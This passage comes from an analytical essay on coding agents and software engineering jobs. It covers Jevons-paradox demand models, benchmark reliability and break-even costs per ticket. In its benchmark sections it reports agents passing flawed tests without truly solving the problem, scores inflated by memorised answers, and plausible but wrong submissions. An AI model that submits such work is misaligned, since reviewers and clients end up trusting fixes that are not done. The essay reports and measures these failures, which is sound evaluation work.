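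The employment figures that Narayanan and Kapoor use are also consistent with this view. The number of computer programmers, whose work they treat as execution only, has been shrinking, though part of the decline may reflect changes in job titles. They expect AI to speed up the trend.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise that current engineers will fill future jobs. Even if total demand holds up, they expect engineers' prospects to differ widely by seniority, location, type of employer and speed in adapting. For engineers who work on tickets, this is close to Ball's forecast that passing tickets to agents and reporting back will not be a valuable job. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful than Ball's warning only about the work these engineers might do instead.

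## The view that cheaper software will raise demand for engineers

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about engineers' jobs is that people buy much more software when it gets cheaper to make. Each program may need fewer hours of engineering, but firms will need more engineers in total if they want enough extra programs.

People in the industry usually call this idea Jevons' paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. According to Rutt's *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain's steam engines were burning less coal per unit of work, but the country was burning more coal overall because cheaper steam power was worth using for more things. In the argument about software, engineers' hours correspond to coal.

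Willison suggested in July 2024 that cheaper code could raise demand for custom software so much that firms would hire more engineers, because each would produce more value for their salary. Osmani's *The Efficiency Paradox* calls this extra demand latent, meaning that it already existed but cost too much to meet. GitLab, which sells a platform for storing and releasing code, forecast in May 2026 that there would be more software and more people building it than ever. Willison hopes so too, but points out that GitLab has a strong incentive to believe this, since it makes money when software teams grow and its share price had halved in a year.

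### When agents take over part of the work

Suppose that agents take over a share *a* of the labour in each unit of software, that they cost next to nothing, and that the price falls in step. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Each unit now takes 1 − *a* of the engineering hours it took before and sells for 1 − *a* of the old price. At that price customers buy (1 − *a*)^(−*e*) times as much software. Multiplying the hours per unit by the units sold gives the new number of engineers:

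engineers employed = (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*) × the old number

The formula restates a model in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) by James Bessen, an economist at Boston University. The model sets the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker, and employment equal to sales divided by output per worker. If agents take over 40 percent of the labour, the results are as follows.

| Price elasticity *e* | Software sold, compared with before | Engineers employed |
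|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 times | about 23 percent fewer |
| 1 | 1.67 times | the same number |
| 1.5 | 2.15 times | about 29 percent more |

The threshold is 1 because, in this model, all customer spending on software goes to pay engineers, so the number of engineers equals total spending divided by the wage. When *e* is exactly 1, customers buy just enough extra software to keep their total spending the same, and employment doesn't change. When *e* is above 1, they spend more in total, and firms hire more engineers.

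In a real software company, engineers' pay is only part of the price. If it is half, and nothing else gets cheaper, a 40 percent saving on engineering lowers the price by only 20 percent. With *e* at 1.5, the firm would then need 16 percent fewer engineers, instead of the 29 percent more it would need if their pay made up the whole price, and jobs would grow only if *e* exceeded about 2.3. The cost of running and checking agents also raises this threshold. But AI may cut the cost of sales and support too, which would lower the price further.

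The formula also breaks down when agents do all the work. With *e* above 1, the number of engineers grows without limit as *a* approaches 1, but when *a* equals 1, each unit needs no engineers. Bessen likewise argues that once a technology replaces people completely, demand for the product no longer creates jobs for them. If agents could specify, write and check routine tickets unaided, cheaper tickets would not bring engineers back to ticket work, however many more tickets firms wanted. Any new jobs would have to come from work that agents cannot finish alone.

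### When agents already in use get cheaper

Agents can also get cheaper without being able to do more tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the cheapest run to solve at least 60 percent of one coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025.

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, derives the general rule for two inputs, labour and capital. With agents in the place of capital, it reads:

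percentage change in engineers = percentage change in agents' price × agents' share of costs × (elasticity of substitution − *e*)

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a firm swaps one input for another when their relative price changes. Suppose that agents make up 20 percent of the cost of software, engineers make up the rest, and agents get 10 percent cheaper. The cost of a unit of software falls by 2 percent, and so does its price. If *e* is 1.5, customers buy 3 percent more, which economists call the scale effect. Firms also use agents for slightly more of the work in each unit, which is the substitution effect. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, about the value that GitHub data suggest, engineers' hours per unit fall by 0.5 percent (20 percent of 10 percent, times 0.25). Firms therefore want 2.5 percent more engineers.

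If agents and engineers were easy to swap, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, engineering hours per unit of software would fall by 4 percent. Sales would still rise by only 3 percent, so firms would want 1 percent fewer engineers.

The two cases have different tipping points because a one percent fall in price goes with a different cut in engineers' hours per unit in each. In the first case, the price falls only because engineers' hours fall, so a one percent lower price means one percent fewer hours per unit, and sales must rise by more than one percent for total hours to grow. In the second, the price falls because agents got cheaper. Each one percent fall in price then cuts hours per unit by a percentage equal to the elasticity of substitution, so *e* must exceed that elasticity for jobs to grow. If that elasticity is 0.25, an *e* of 0.5 would be enough to add jobs.

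This second result is better for engineers, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it when they combine price-elastic demand with a low elasticity of substitution. But agents are also taking on new tasks, so both cases apply at once. In *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (2025), Rajesh Narayanan of Louisiana State University (not Kapoor's co-author) and Pace assume that the elasticity of substitution rises as models improve. In their model, once the elasticity passes 1, spending on AI rises as AI gets cheaper, and people's share of the market shrinks.

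That result shows an ambiguity in how people use Jevons' name. When Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote in January 2025 that "Jevons paradox strikes again", he was predicting that AI use would soar. Demand for agents can soar even while demand for engineers falls.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas hold wages fixed. If firms compete for scarce engineers, pay rises and some of the extra demand goes into salaries instead of new jobs. If demand is weak, pay falls, which saves some of the jobs that would be lost at fixed wages.

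They also assume that competition forces prices down to cost. Economists treat this as a long-run result because new firms keep entering until the price falls to what a unit costs to make (Angrist 2017, *Notes on Labor Demand*). A supplier whose customers cannot easily leave may keep its old price for years. In the 40 percent example, it would then sell no more software and need 40 percent fewer engineers, whatever the value of *e*. But an employer whose engineers build software for its own use gets the saving directly and can decide at once to build more.

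Finally, demand for software takes time to grow. A firm can leave a post unfilled this month, but a new product takes a year or more to think up, build and sell. Crane and Soto therefore consider job growth from elastic demand more likely in the long run than the short run.

Relaxing these assumptions can move the tipping point a long way. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers apply for the same jobs as people and firms bear a cost when they dismiss someone. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, which would add jobs in the first formula, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, more because firms hired less than because they laid people off. Unemployment rose by 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 with an elasticity of 8. AI did about a third of the work in each case. The simulation is not specific to software, but it suggests that an elasticity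 above 1 does not guarantee more jobs for engineers.

### What happened when earlier tools made software cheaper

In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, published by his research group at Boston University, Bessen (2026) calculates that the real output of US software has grown by about 9.3 percent a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, as developers got automated testing, cloud computing and open-source components, and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Over the whole period, output per developer rose by 150 percent. At those rates, total output would have increased about sevenfold and the number of developers nearly threefold.

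Bessen counts 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only 1.7 million, so the two counts must cover different groups. Bessen also says that prices fell and cites others' research on how fast, but he gives no price series of his own.

He concludes that demand for software has been elastic for decades, and that a further 50 percent gain in productivity should add jobs as earlier gains did. The figures fit that conclusion. If prices fell as fast as output per developer rose, a little over 4 percent a year, then output grew about twice as fast as prices fell, which suggests an *e* of roughly 2. But this estimate holds only if falling prices caused all the growth in demand. Between 2003 and 2025 people also got richer, bought smartphones and moved their shopping and banking online. If those changes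 would have raised demand by about 5 percent a year on their own, the same figures fit an *e* of 1, at which better tools add no jobs.

Nobody seems to have published a direct estimate of *e* for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies Jevons' idea to software and treats the size of the response as an open empirical question. The nearest estimate, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), is for AI models, which are an input to software. It puts the short-run elasticity just above 1, but Demirer and colleagues call it preliminary and see limited scope for Jevons effects. A good estimate for software would need prices that fell for some customers and not for others, for reasons unrelated to demand. It would also need a common unit to price, and there is no obvious one for a tax program and a video game. Until somebody solves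 those problems, a claim that *e* is above 1 rests on a judgement about history.

### Whether demand will run out

The history of other industries suggests that *e* does not stay high forever. Bessen (2019) estimated *e* for three American manufacturing industries but calls the results very rough.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
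| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' use of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had about as much clothing as they wanted. The number of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

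Bessen's explanation is that customers buy a product for its most valuable uses first. While the price is high, many other uses are not worth the money, and each price cut makes more of them worthwhile. Once the price is low, customers already use the product for nearly everything they want, so further cuts hardly raise demand.

American output per worker in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year between the middle of the nineteenth century and the early twentieth, not much slower than the 3 percent in cotton and steel. Yet farming's share of employment fell while cotton mills and steelworks added workers. People can eat only so much, however cheap food becomes, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as the essential difference between farming and software. They estimate that the amount of software produced has grown a millionfold, note that a modern car runs on about a hundred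 million lines of code, and see no sign of a limit.

Small jobs that have never been worth an engineer's time are better evidence of unmet demand than lines of code, since agents can produce code in bulk whether or not customers want it. At $94 an hour, a week of a median developer's work costs about $3,800. A tool that saves one office worker an hour a month, worth perhaps $600 a year, would take more than six years to pay for itself. If an agent and two hours of an engineer's attention can produce the tool for $200, it pays for itself in four months. Every large organisation probably has hundreds of such jobs.

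Demand for consumer apps could saturate, as demand for food does, long before demand for the internal systems of businesses. People have a limited number of hours in which to look at apps, and Malo and colleagues cite evidence that app marketplaces have gained many new applications without a matching rise in total use. Software that runs unattended, such as a program that checks invoices overnight, is not limited by people's time.

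Bessen's model implies that faster progress creates jobs faster while *e* is above 1, but also that prices fall sooner to the level at which *e* drops below 1. Cloth took more than a century to reach that level. Bessen limited his 2019 argument to the following ten or twenty years, partly because markets might be saturated after that.

### Customers who build their own software

If coding agents make software cheap to produce, customers may build their own. The New York firm that complained about its invoice date could ask an agent for a small invoicing tool instead of waiting for the billing company to fix the fault. Malo and colleagues compare the costs of buying and building. A buyer pays for the subscription, integration and administration, and bears the cost of being tied to a supplier. A builder pays for producing the first version, checking it, moving the data, and hosting and maintaining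 the tool, and bears the expected cost of its failures. Agents have cut the cost of the first version, but it is not clear how far they have cut the other costs of building.

In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, taken in May and June 2026, 32 percent said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could build an equivalent with coding agents. The survey did not cover how much money was involved or whether the tools worked. In a Stack Overflow survey of developers the same year, 13,338 respondents built software in-house. Most of them made small scripts or tools for their own team, and only 18.6 percent were replacing a paid supplier.

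National figures do not yet show a shift toward in-house software. Between 2022 and 2025, the in-house share of US firms' software spending fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent, while the share spent on ready-made packages rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent. A change would be slow to appear in these figures because statisticians value in-house software at what firms pay their developers, so the measured value stays the same if the same staff build twice as much.

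The first version of a program can be far from a replacement for the commercial product it copies. On 30 September 2026 the open-source Craft project began publishing its own versions of twelve well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Within 12 days it had 2.6 million lines of code, and agents had helped to write much of it. Its developers still label nine of the programs alpha and the other three pre-alpha, and rate the typical one about half ready for real work.

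Customers who build their own software are a bigger threat to software vendors than to engineers. Suppose a vendor with ten engineers has 1,000 customers, and 100 of them leave to run their own tools, each needing a tenth of an engineer's time for upkeep. The vendor loses a tenth of its sales, but the departing customers together need ten engineers, as many as the vendor employs. Building the same thing a hundred times is wasteful, but it creates work for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers already work for firms outside the software industry, and think that share may grow. The argument fails if the tools need hardly any upkeep, or if the people who maintain them are not engineers.

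### Who would do the extra work

Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, agrees that cheaper code means more software but not that it means more developers. He thinks companies are short of good ideas rather than developers' time, so extra capacity does not lead to more good products. He also expects the largest wave of new software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who have never employed a developer and never will. In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj similarly objects that people who apply the paradox to jobs assume the same workers will do the extra work.

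Schmidt's point about ideas amounts to a claim that *e* is low for the firms that employ developers, but he doesn't measure it. Firms' long backlogs of tickets, many of them already specified, are evidence against the claim. However, tickets wait in a backlog partly because they are worth little, and clearing the backlog once would not keep a team busy for years.

The first example helps quantify his point about restaurant owners. With 40 percent less labour needed per unit of software and an *e* of 1.5, customers end up with 2.15 times as much software, and firms employ 29 percent more engineers if engineers make all of it. If people in other jobs made more than about 23 percent of all software, or roughly two-fifths of the extra software, firms would need fewer engineers than before.

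Accounting software destroyed many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry as a whole grew (Fortune, 2026). The software industry could follow the same pattern, with engineers on routine tickets losing jobs while the growth goes to people who decide what a firm should build, or to an accounts clerk with a coding agent. Crane and Soto also expect that people in other occupations may take up coding with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who dispute this forecast, concede that the disagreement may partly be over what to call an engineer. They are confident only that people will spend more time getting computers to do new things.

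A restaurant owner who builds her own booking page takes no work from developers, because she would never have paid a developer's rate for it. But an accounts clerk who uses an agent to add a column to a report is doing work that engineers used to get as tickets.

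## Whether agents finish tickets to an acceptable standard

Suppose an agent fixes the invoice date by subtracting four hours from the server's clock. A test based on the product manager's example passes, because the invoice produced at 8:30 p.m. on 31 March now carries that date. The customer in New York sees correct dates all summer and is satisfied. A careful reviewer would still reject the change, because New York is five hours behind universal time in winter. An invoice produced there at 11:30 p.m. on 31 December would be dated 1 January of the next year.

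Whether this ticket is finished depends on who is judging and when. Researchers use four standards, roughly from weak to strong:

- The change passes tests that the agent never saw.
- A maintainer, someone who decides which changes enter an open-source program, would merge it.
- A client would accept it as paid work.
- The code is still sound months later.

The order is only rough, because clients judge only what they can see. The four-hour fix, for example, would satisfy this client until the clocks change in November, when it would stop working.

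### Passing hidden tests

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, dates from 2023. According to Bhati, it contains 2,294 GitHub issues from twelve Python projects, along with the pull requests that resolved them. An agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass tests that failed on the old code without breaking tests that already passed.

Some SWE-bench issues were too vague, or had tests that were too specific, to assess agents fairly. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to an issue, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. These 500 resemble routine tickets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes them as mainly simple bugs in a few well-known programs. In the 95 that METR (2026) examined, the human fix changed about 17 lines on average.

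The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The first was faulty tests. Engineers audited 138 issues that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems with 59.4 percent of them. One issue was a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another case, the original pull request fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the issue described only one.

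About 82 of the benchmark's issues, a sixth of the total, are faulty. If these can be solved only by luck or inside knowledge, an agent with neither could score at most about 84 percent. The best agents had already reached 81 percent.

The second reason was that SWE-bench uses public code, so some of the answers were in the models' training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some issues. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it used a detail from its training data on Django's release notes, which was that a later version had added the parameter the hidden tests required.

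Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so by 2026 a gain of a few points no longer showed that agents had become better at fixing bugs. OpenAI recommended a replacement with longer tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, the reviewing engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which could help agents by letting an incomplete fix pass.

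### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

METR measured how much such tests miss. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them. Because maintainers differ in what they will accept, METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, and METR scaled the models' results to that human baseline.

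Even on that scale, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem.

However, a ticket can still be finished after the first attempt is rejected. An engineer revises her change after a reviewer comments and submits it again, but the agents had only one try. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. On the other hand, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

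*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would accept a change. The researchers work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write tasks from programs they look after and list the requirements for each. Some requirements are blocking, and a change that fails any of them scores zero.

The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out on 27 October. More than 20 maintainers built it, spending over 40 hours on each task. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions change 67 percent more files, in programs that are 25 percent larger. The grading also gives more weight to requirements that a request implies but doesn't state. If the same bug affects two parallel parts of a program and the request mentions only one, the agent must fix both, as a good engineer would.

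| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 60% |

In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gap between models widened sharply in the new version because the weaker models lost a larger share of their scores. A firm that chooses a weaker model to save money probably loses little performance on small, clear tickets but a lot on large or half-specified ones.

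A change that meets every blocking requirement can still lose marks on the others, so Fable 5.2's score of 49.1 percent does not mean that 49.1 percent of its changes were fit to merge. If the score is an average over attempts, at least 49 percent of the attempts met all the blocking requirements, and probably more did.

### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the client's brief and input files, and three people compared each result with the professional's work and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. More than a third of the agents' submissions were incomplete,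 and over a sixth contained corrupted or unusable files.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen sixteenfold in 13 months, though not only because the models were better. For the mid-2026 results, the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with over 30 professional programs, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

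The index is only indirect evidence about tickets. It covers design, architecture, video and audio as well as software, and Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development (work on code that runs on a server) because their evaluation platform could not easily show it. They also left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The invoice ticket would not have qualified, because it changes server code after a discussion with the finance team.

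*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 Upwork jobs that are more like routine tickets. The jobs are simple and well defined, have a fixed price and a verified payment, and cover eight fields including software development. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 requirements for each job, marked the critical ones, and judged the agents' work on each requirement with a written comment. These comments resemble a code review. The design also lets researchers compare agents working alone with agents that get a person's help.

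In Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiment, agents improved their code even when told only that it had failed. A benchmark that allows one attempt therefore understates what an agent can finish with a reviewer, but the reviewer's time adds to the cost.

### Whether the change lasts

There is the least evidence on whether agents meet the strictest standard. In April 2026 Bhati called for long-term studies of programs in which agents make many of the changes. Bhati's reason to expect problems is that agents tend to add code and make local repairs, because writing code is easy for them and redesigning a program uses a lot of tokens.

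In *SWE-chat*, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents, only 44 percent of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. This is not an acceptance rate for tickets, because discarded drafts lower the figure even when the ticket ends well. The developers also chose to contribute their sessions, so they may not be typical. Because commits come before review and release, the figure does not measure whether the surviving code lasted.

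Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests are closer to real ticket work, because an agent has to build on its own earlier changes. If every request carried the same risk and one lasting mistake spoiled the chain, Opus 5.5's 67 percent success rate on the chains would imply about 98 percent per request, compared with 95 percent for Opus 4.8 four months earlier. At that rate, a team that closed 100 tickets a month would add about two lasting faults every month, and later changes would build on them. The benchmark has no figure for engineers on the same chains, so we don't know whether they would leave fewer faults.

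### Which tickets agents finish

The best agents are now reliable on small, clear tickets. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. The agent succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92 percent, with a median time of 5.4 minutes. It failed one task on every run. If each task had three runs, that task accounts for three of the five failures, and the agent failed only two of the 60 runs on the other tasks.

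Agents do worse when a request is incomplete. Cognition reports from its experience with Devin that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in. This admission is more credible than most statements from sellers of agents because Cognition would gain from claiming the opposite. It is also consistent with the *SWE-RPG* results on unstated requirements.

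Agents also find large programs and wide changes harder, although the evidence is less clear. Scores fell between the two versions of FrontierCode, but Cognition increased both the size of the changes and the strictness of the grading, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from size. Agents may also do worse on firms' private programs. Epoch AI questions whether results on famous public projects carry over to private code, which models are much less likely to have seen in training.

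Agents also fail when they lack information that a colleague would have. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to gather context and use several tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These were not software tickets, but an agent working on a ticket has the same problem when the explanation for a strange line of code is in an old email, or when it has no password for the system in which the fault appears.

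Evidence is hardest to find on tickets that involve more than one team. SWE-bench and FrontierCode both give the agent one program and one request. Suppose the billing address for the invoice ticket is in a database that another team runs, and that team must first agree to share it. An agent could write both halves of the change in minutes and still wait two weeks for permission, as an engineer would, so no benchmark score would predict how long the ticket took.

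### Failures that look like successes

A reviewer loses only a few seconds to a crash or an empty file. An agent does more harm when it submits a plausible change that is wrong. In the Remote Labor Index, one project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed.

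The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models until its average success rate matched theirs. On newer models its estimates were much too high. It put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8's at 18.8 percent, while human evaluators put them at 6.3 and 8.3 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so such a judge can track progress, but a manager who relied on it would have thought that agents finished two or three times as much work as they did.

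Software tests also overstate agents' success, though usually by less. Shen and colleagues' stronger tests reject 18.6 percent of the submissions that had passed, and METR's maintainers turned down about half on a first reading. The figures measure different things, since a maintainer may reject working code for being badly written. Together they suggest that when an agent reports that all tests pass, the chance that a reviewer will need to change something has been roughly between one in five and one in two. Agents may have improved since METR's sample, whose newest model dates from September 2025.

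### From benchmark scores to a firm's tickets

Benchmark makers look for tasks that the best models still fail, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes its tasks as hard issues, and version 2.0 is harder. A score of 49 percent on such tasks understates how often the same agent would finish a ticket to add a column to a report. Kryukov and Petrov's 92 percent is a better guide to tickets of that kind.

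Other features of benchmarks also make agents look more capable than they are. Each task comes with a written description of what is wanted, the necessary files and a computer on which the program already runs. In a firm, an engineer may spend an hour finding out how to reproduce a fault before an agent can start. Grading also favours work that is easy to check, and Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models specifically for the benchmark.

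Merge rates in working projects reflect more of these difficulties, but they depend heavily on which tickets people give to agents. If a team gives agents only spelling corrections and library updates, reviewers will merge nearly all the changes. If it gives them the tickets nobody cares about, a reviewer may leave a correct change unmerged for months. A fair comparison of agents and engineers would have to use the same type of ticket for both.

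Accounts from companies that sell agents are weaker evidence. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. That may well be true, but the company chose which successes to announce, and a manager deciding what to assign to agents needs to know how many attempts failed.

The number of tickets an agent finishes depends heavily on the standard, as a rough calculation shows. If 80 of a team's next 100 tickets resemble the Rails tasks and 20 resemble those in FrontierCode 2.0, an agent with success rates of 92 and 49 percent would finish about 83 on its first attempt, provided that all its solutions to the Rails-like tickets were fit to merge. The total falls to about 70 if stronger checks would reject 18.6 percent of those solutions, and to about 47 if maintainers would turn down half,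 as in METR's experiment. The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic for the agents of December 2026, but even at the highest, somebody would have to notice, diagnose and finish the other 17 tickets.

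## What an accepted ticket costs when overhead is counted

Tickets that an agent fails to finish also cost money. Somebody has to describe the task, read the result and discover that it is wrong before an engineer can start again, and the firm still pays for the tokens. An agent is cheaper than an engineer only if the tickets it finishes save more than the failed ones cost.

### One attempt, with an engineer as fallback

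Suppose an engineer costs her employer *w* dollars an hour, including shares, benefits and taxes, and would need *H* hours to do a ticket herself. Without an agent, the ticket costs:

engineer alone = *w* × *H*

With an agent, somebody first spends *S* hours specifying the task in enough detail. The agent then works and uses *T* dollars' worth of tokens, and somebody spends *R* hours reviewing the change. With probability *p* the change is fit to merge. Otherwise the engineer discards it and does the ticket in *H* hours, as she would have done at the start. On average, the ticket costs:

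agent with fallback = *w* × (*S* + *R*) + *T* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *H*

Setting the two costs equal and solving for *p* gives the success rate above which the agent is cheaper:

break-even *p* = (*S* + *R*) / *H* + *T* / (*w* × *H*)

The first term is the time people spend on the agent's attempt, as a share of the time the ticket would take by hand. The second is the token bill as a share of what the engineer would cost.

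*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, estimates costs in this way but leaves out the time spent specifying a task. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. Across 220 tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task, worth $361 at median wages. An expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess one piece of work.

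Review and rework used up most of the apparent saving. GPT-5 did the tasks at 1/474 of the professionals' cost, and experts preferred its work 39 percent of the time. Once Patwardhan and colleagues added the cost of reviewing every result and redoing the rejected ones, the professionals cost only 1.18 times as much as using GPT-5. The older GPT-4o won 12.5 percent of comparisons, and using it cost more than having the professionals do all the work themselves. Both results fit the break-even formula, which puts the threshold at a win rate of about 24 percent ($86 divided by $361).

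The experts set a harder test than a ticket reviewer would, because work that was good enough still failed if the professional's was better. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they judged only about 29 percent of it bad or catastrophic. If a firm accepted everything else, GPT-5 would have succeeded on about 82 percent of tasks, at less than half the professionals' cost. The 109 minutes may also be too long for a routine ticket, since the graders were new to the task, while a colleague who reviews a small change usually knows the program.

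### Three tickets

The table applies the formula to three tickets. An engineer at $160 an hour falls between the median developer, at about $94, and a senior Google engineer, at over $200.

| | Four-hour ticket | Half-hour ticket | Four-hour ticket, lower pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an engineer's hour | $160 | $160 | $25 |
| Specifying and reviewing | 0.75 hours, $120 | 0.4 hours, $64 | 0.75 hours, $19 |
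| Tokens | $10 | $5 | $10 |
| Agent's success rate | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Average cost of redoing failures | $192 | $8 | $30 |
| **Agent with fallback** | **$322** | **$77** | **$59** |
| **Engineer alone** | **$640** | **$80** | **$100** |
| Break-even success rate | 20% | 86% | 29% |

The agent halves the cost of the four-hour ticket even though it fails three times in ten. It would still save money at any success rate from 47 to 83 percent, the range estimated for a mixed set of tickets in the previous section. The ticket would cost $469 at 47 percent and $239 at 83 percent.

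A half-hour ticket costs about the same whether the agent or the engineer does it, even though the agent succeeds nine times in ten. Describing the task and reading the change take 24 minutes, and the engineer could have finished the job in 30. At a success rate of 83 percent, using the agent would cost about $3 more. This runs against the common advice to start by giving agents the smallest tickets. Agents finish small tickets most reliably, but these tickets leave the least work to save. A firm can lower the cost per ticket by describing ten similar tickets at once, such as ten outdated libraries to replace, which spreads the time spent on the description over all of them.

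The comparison is also unfair to the agent because it leaves out the time a colleague normally spends reviewing an engineer's change. Patwardhan and colleagues' formula leaves this out too. If reviewing the engineer's half-hour fix takes 0.2 hours, her fix costs $112 and the agent's about $80, so the agent saves $32 instead of $3. On small tickets, the saving depends mainly on how much longer people take to specify and review an agent's change than an engineer's. Few firms know this, because trackers rarely record hours.

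If the first attempt fails, the firm can have the agent try again. Suppose the 0.75 hours spent on the four-hour ticket are 0.25 for specifying and 0.5 for review. A second attempt then costs $90, for another review and more tokens, and is worth making if it has more than a 14 percent chance of saving the $640. If it succeeded 70 percent of the time, like the first, the average cost would fall from $322 to about $215. But an agent that fails a ticket once is likely to fail it again. In Kryukov and Petrov's tests, the agent failed one task on every run. Repeated attempts can also make a weak agent more expensive. In Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation, trying again until the work was good enough made GPT-5 more economical but made GPT-4o cost nearly twice as much as the professional, since each failure required another review.

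An engineer also saves money if she can tell in advance which tickets an agent will fail. A success rate of 70 percent may mean that the agent always finishes 70 tickets in 100 and never the other 30. If she recognised those 30 and did them herself, the average cost per ticket would fall from $322 to $283.

The third column shows why high pay strengthens the case for agents. Every cost in the formula except the token bill rises and falls with *w*. Ten dollars of tokens costs as much as about four minutes of an engineer at $160 an hour, but 24 minutes of an engineer at $25. On the four-hour ticket, the agent is cheaper until the token bill reaches $328 at the higher rate, but only $51 at the lower one. Agents therefore save a firm in San Francisco more than a firm that employs engineers in a country with low pay. They also reduce the savings from moving work to lower-paid engineers. If both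 engineers work equally fast, moving the ticket to the cheaper one saves $540 without agents and $263 with them.

### When a bug escapes

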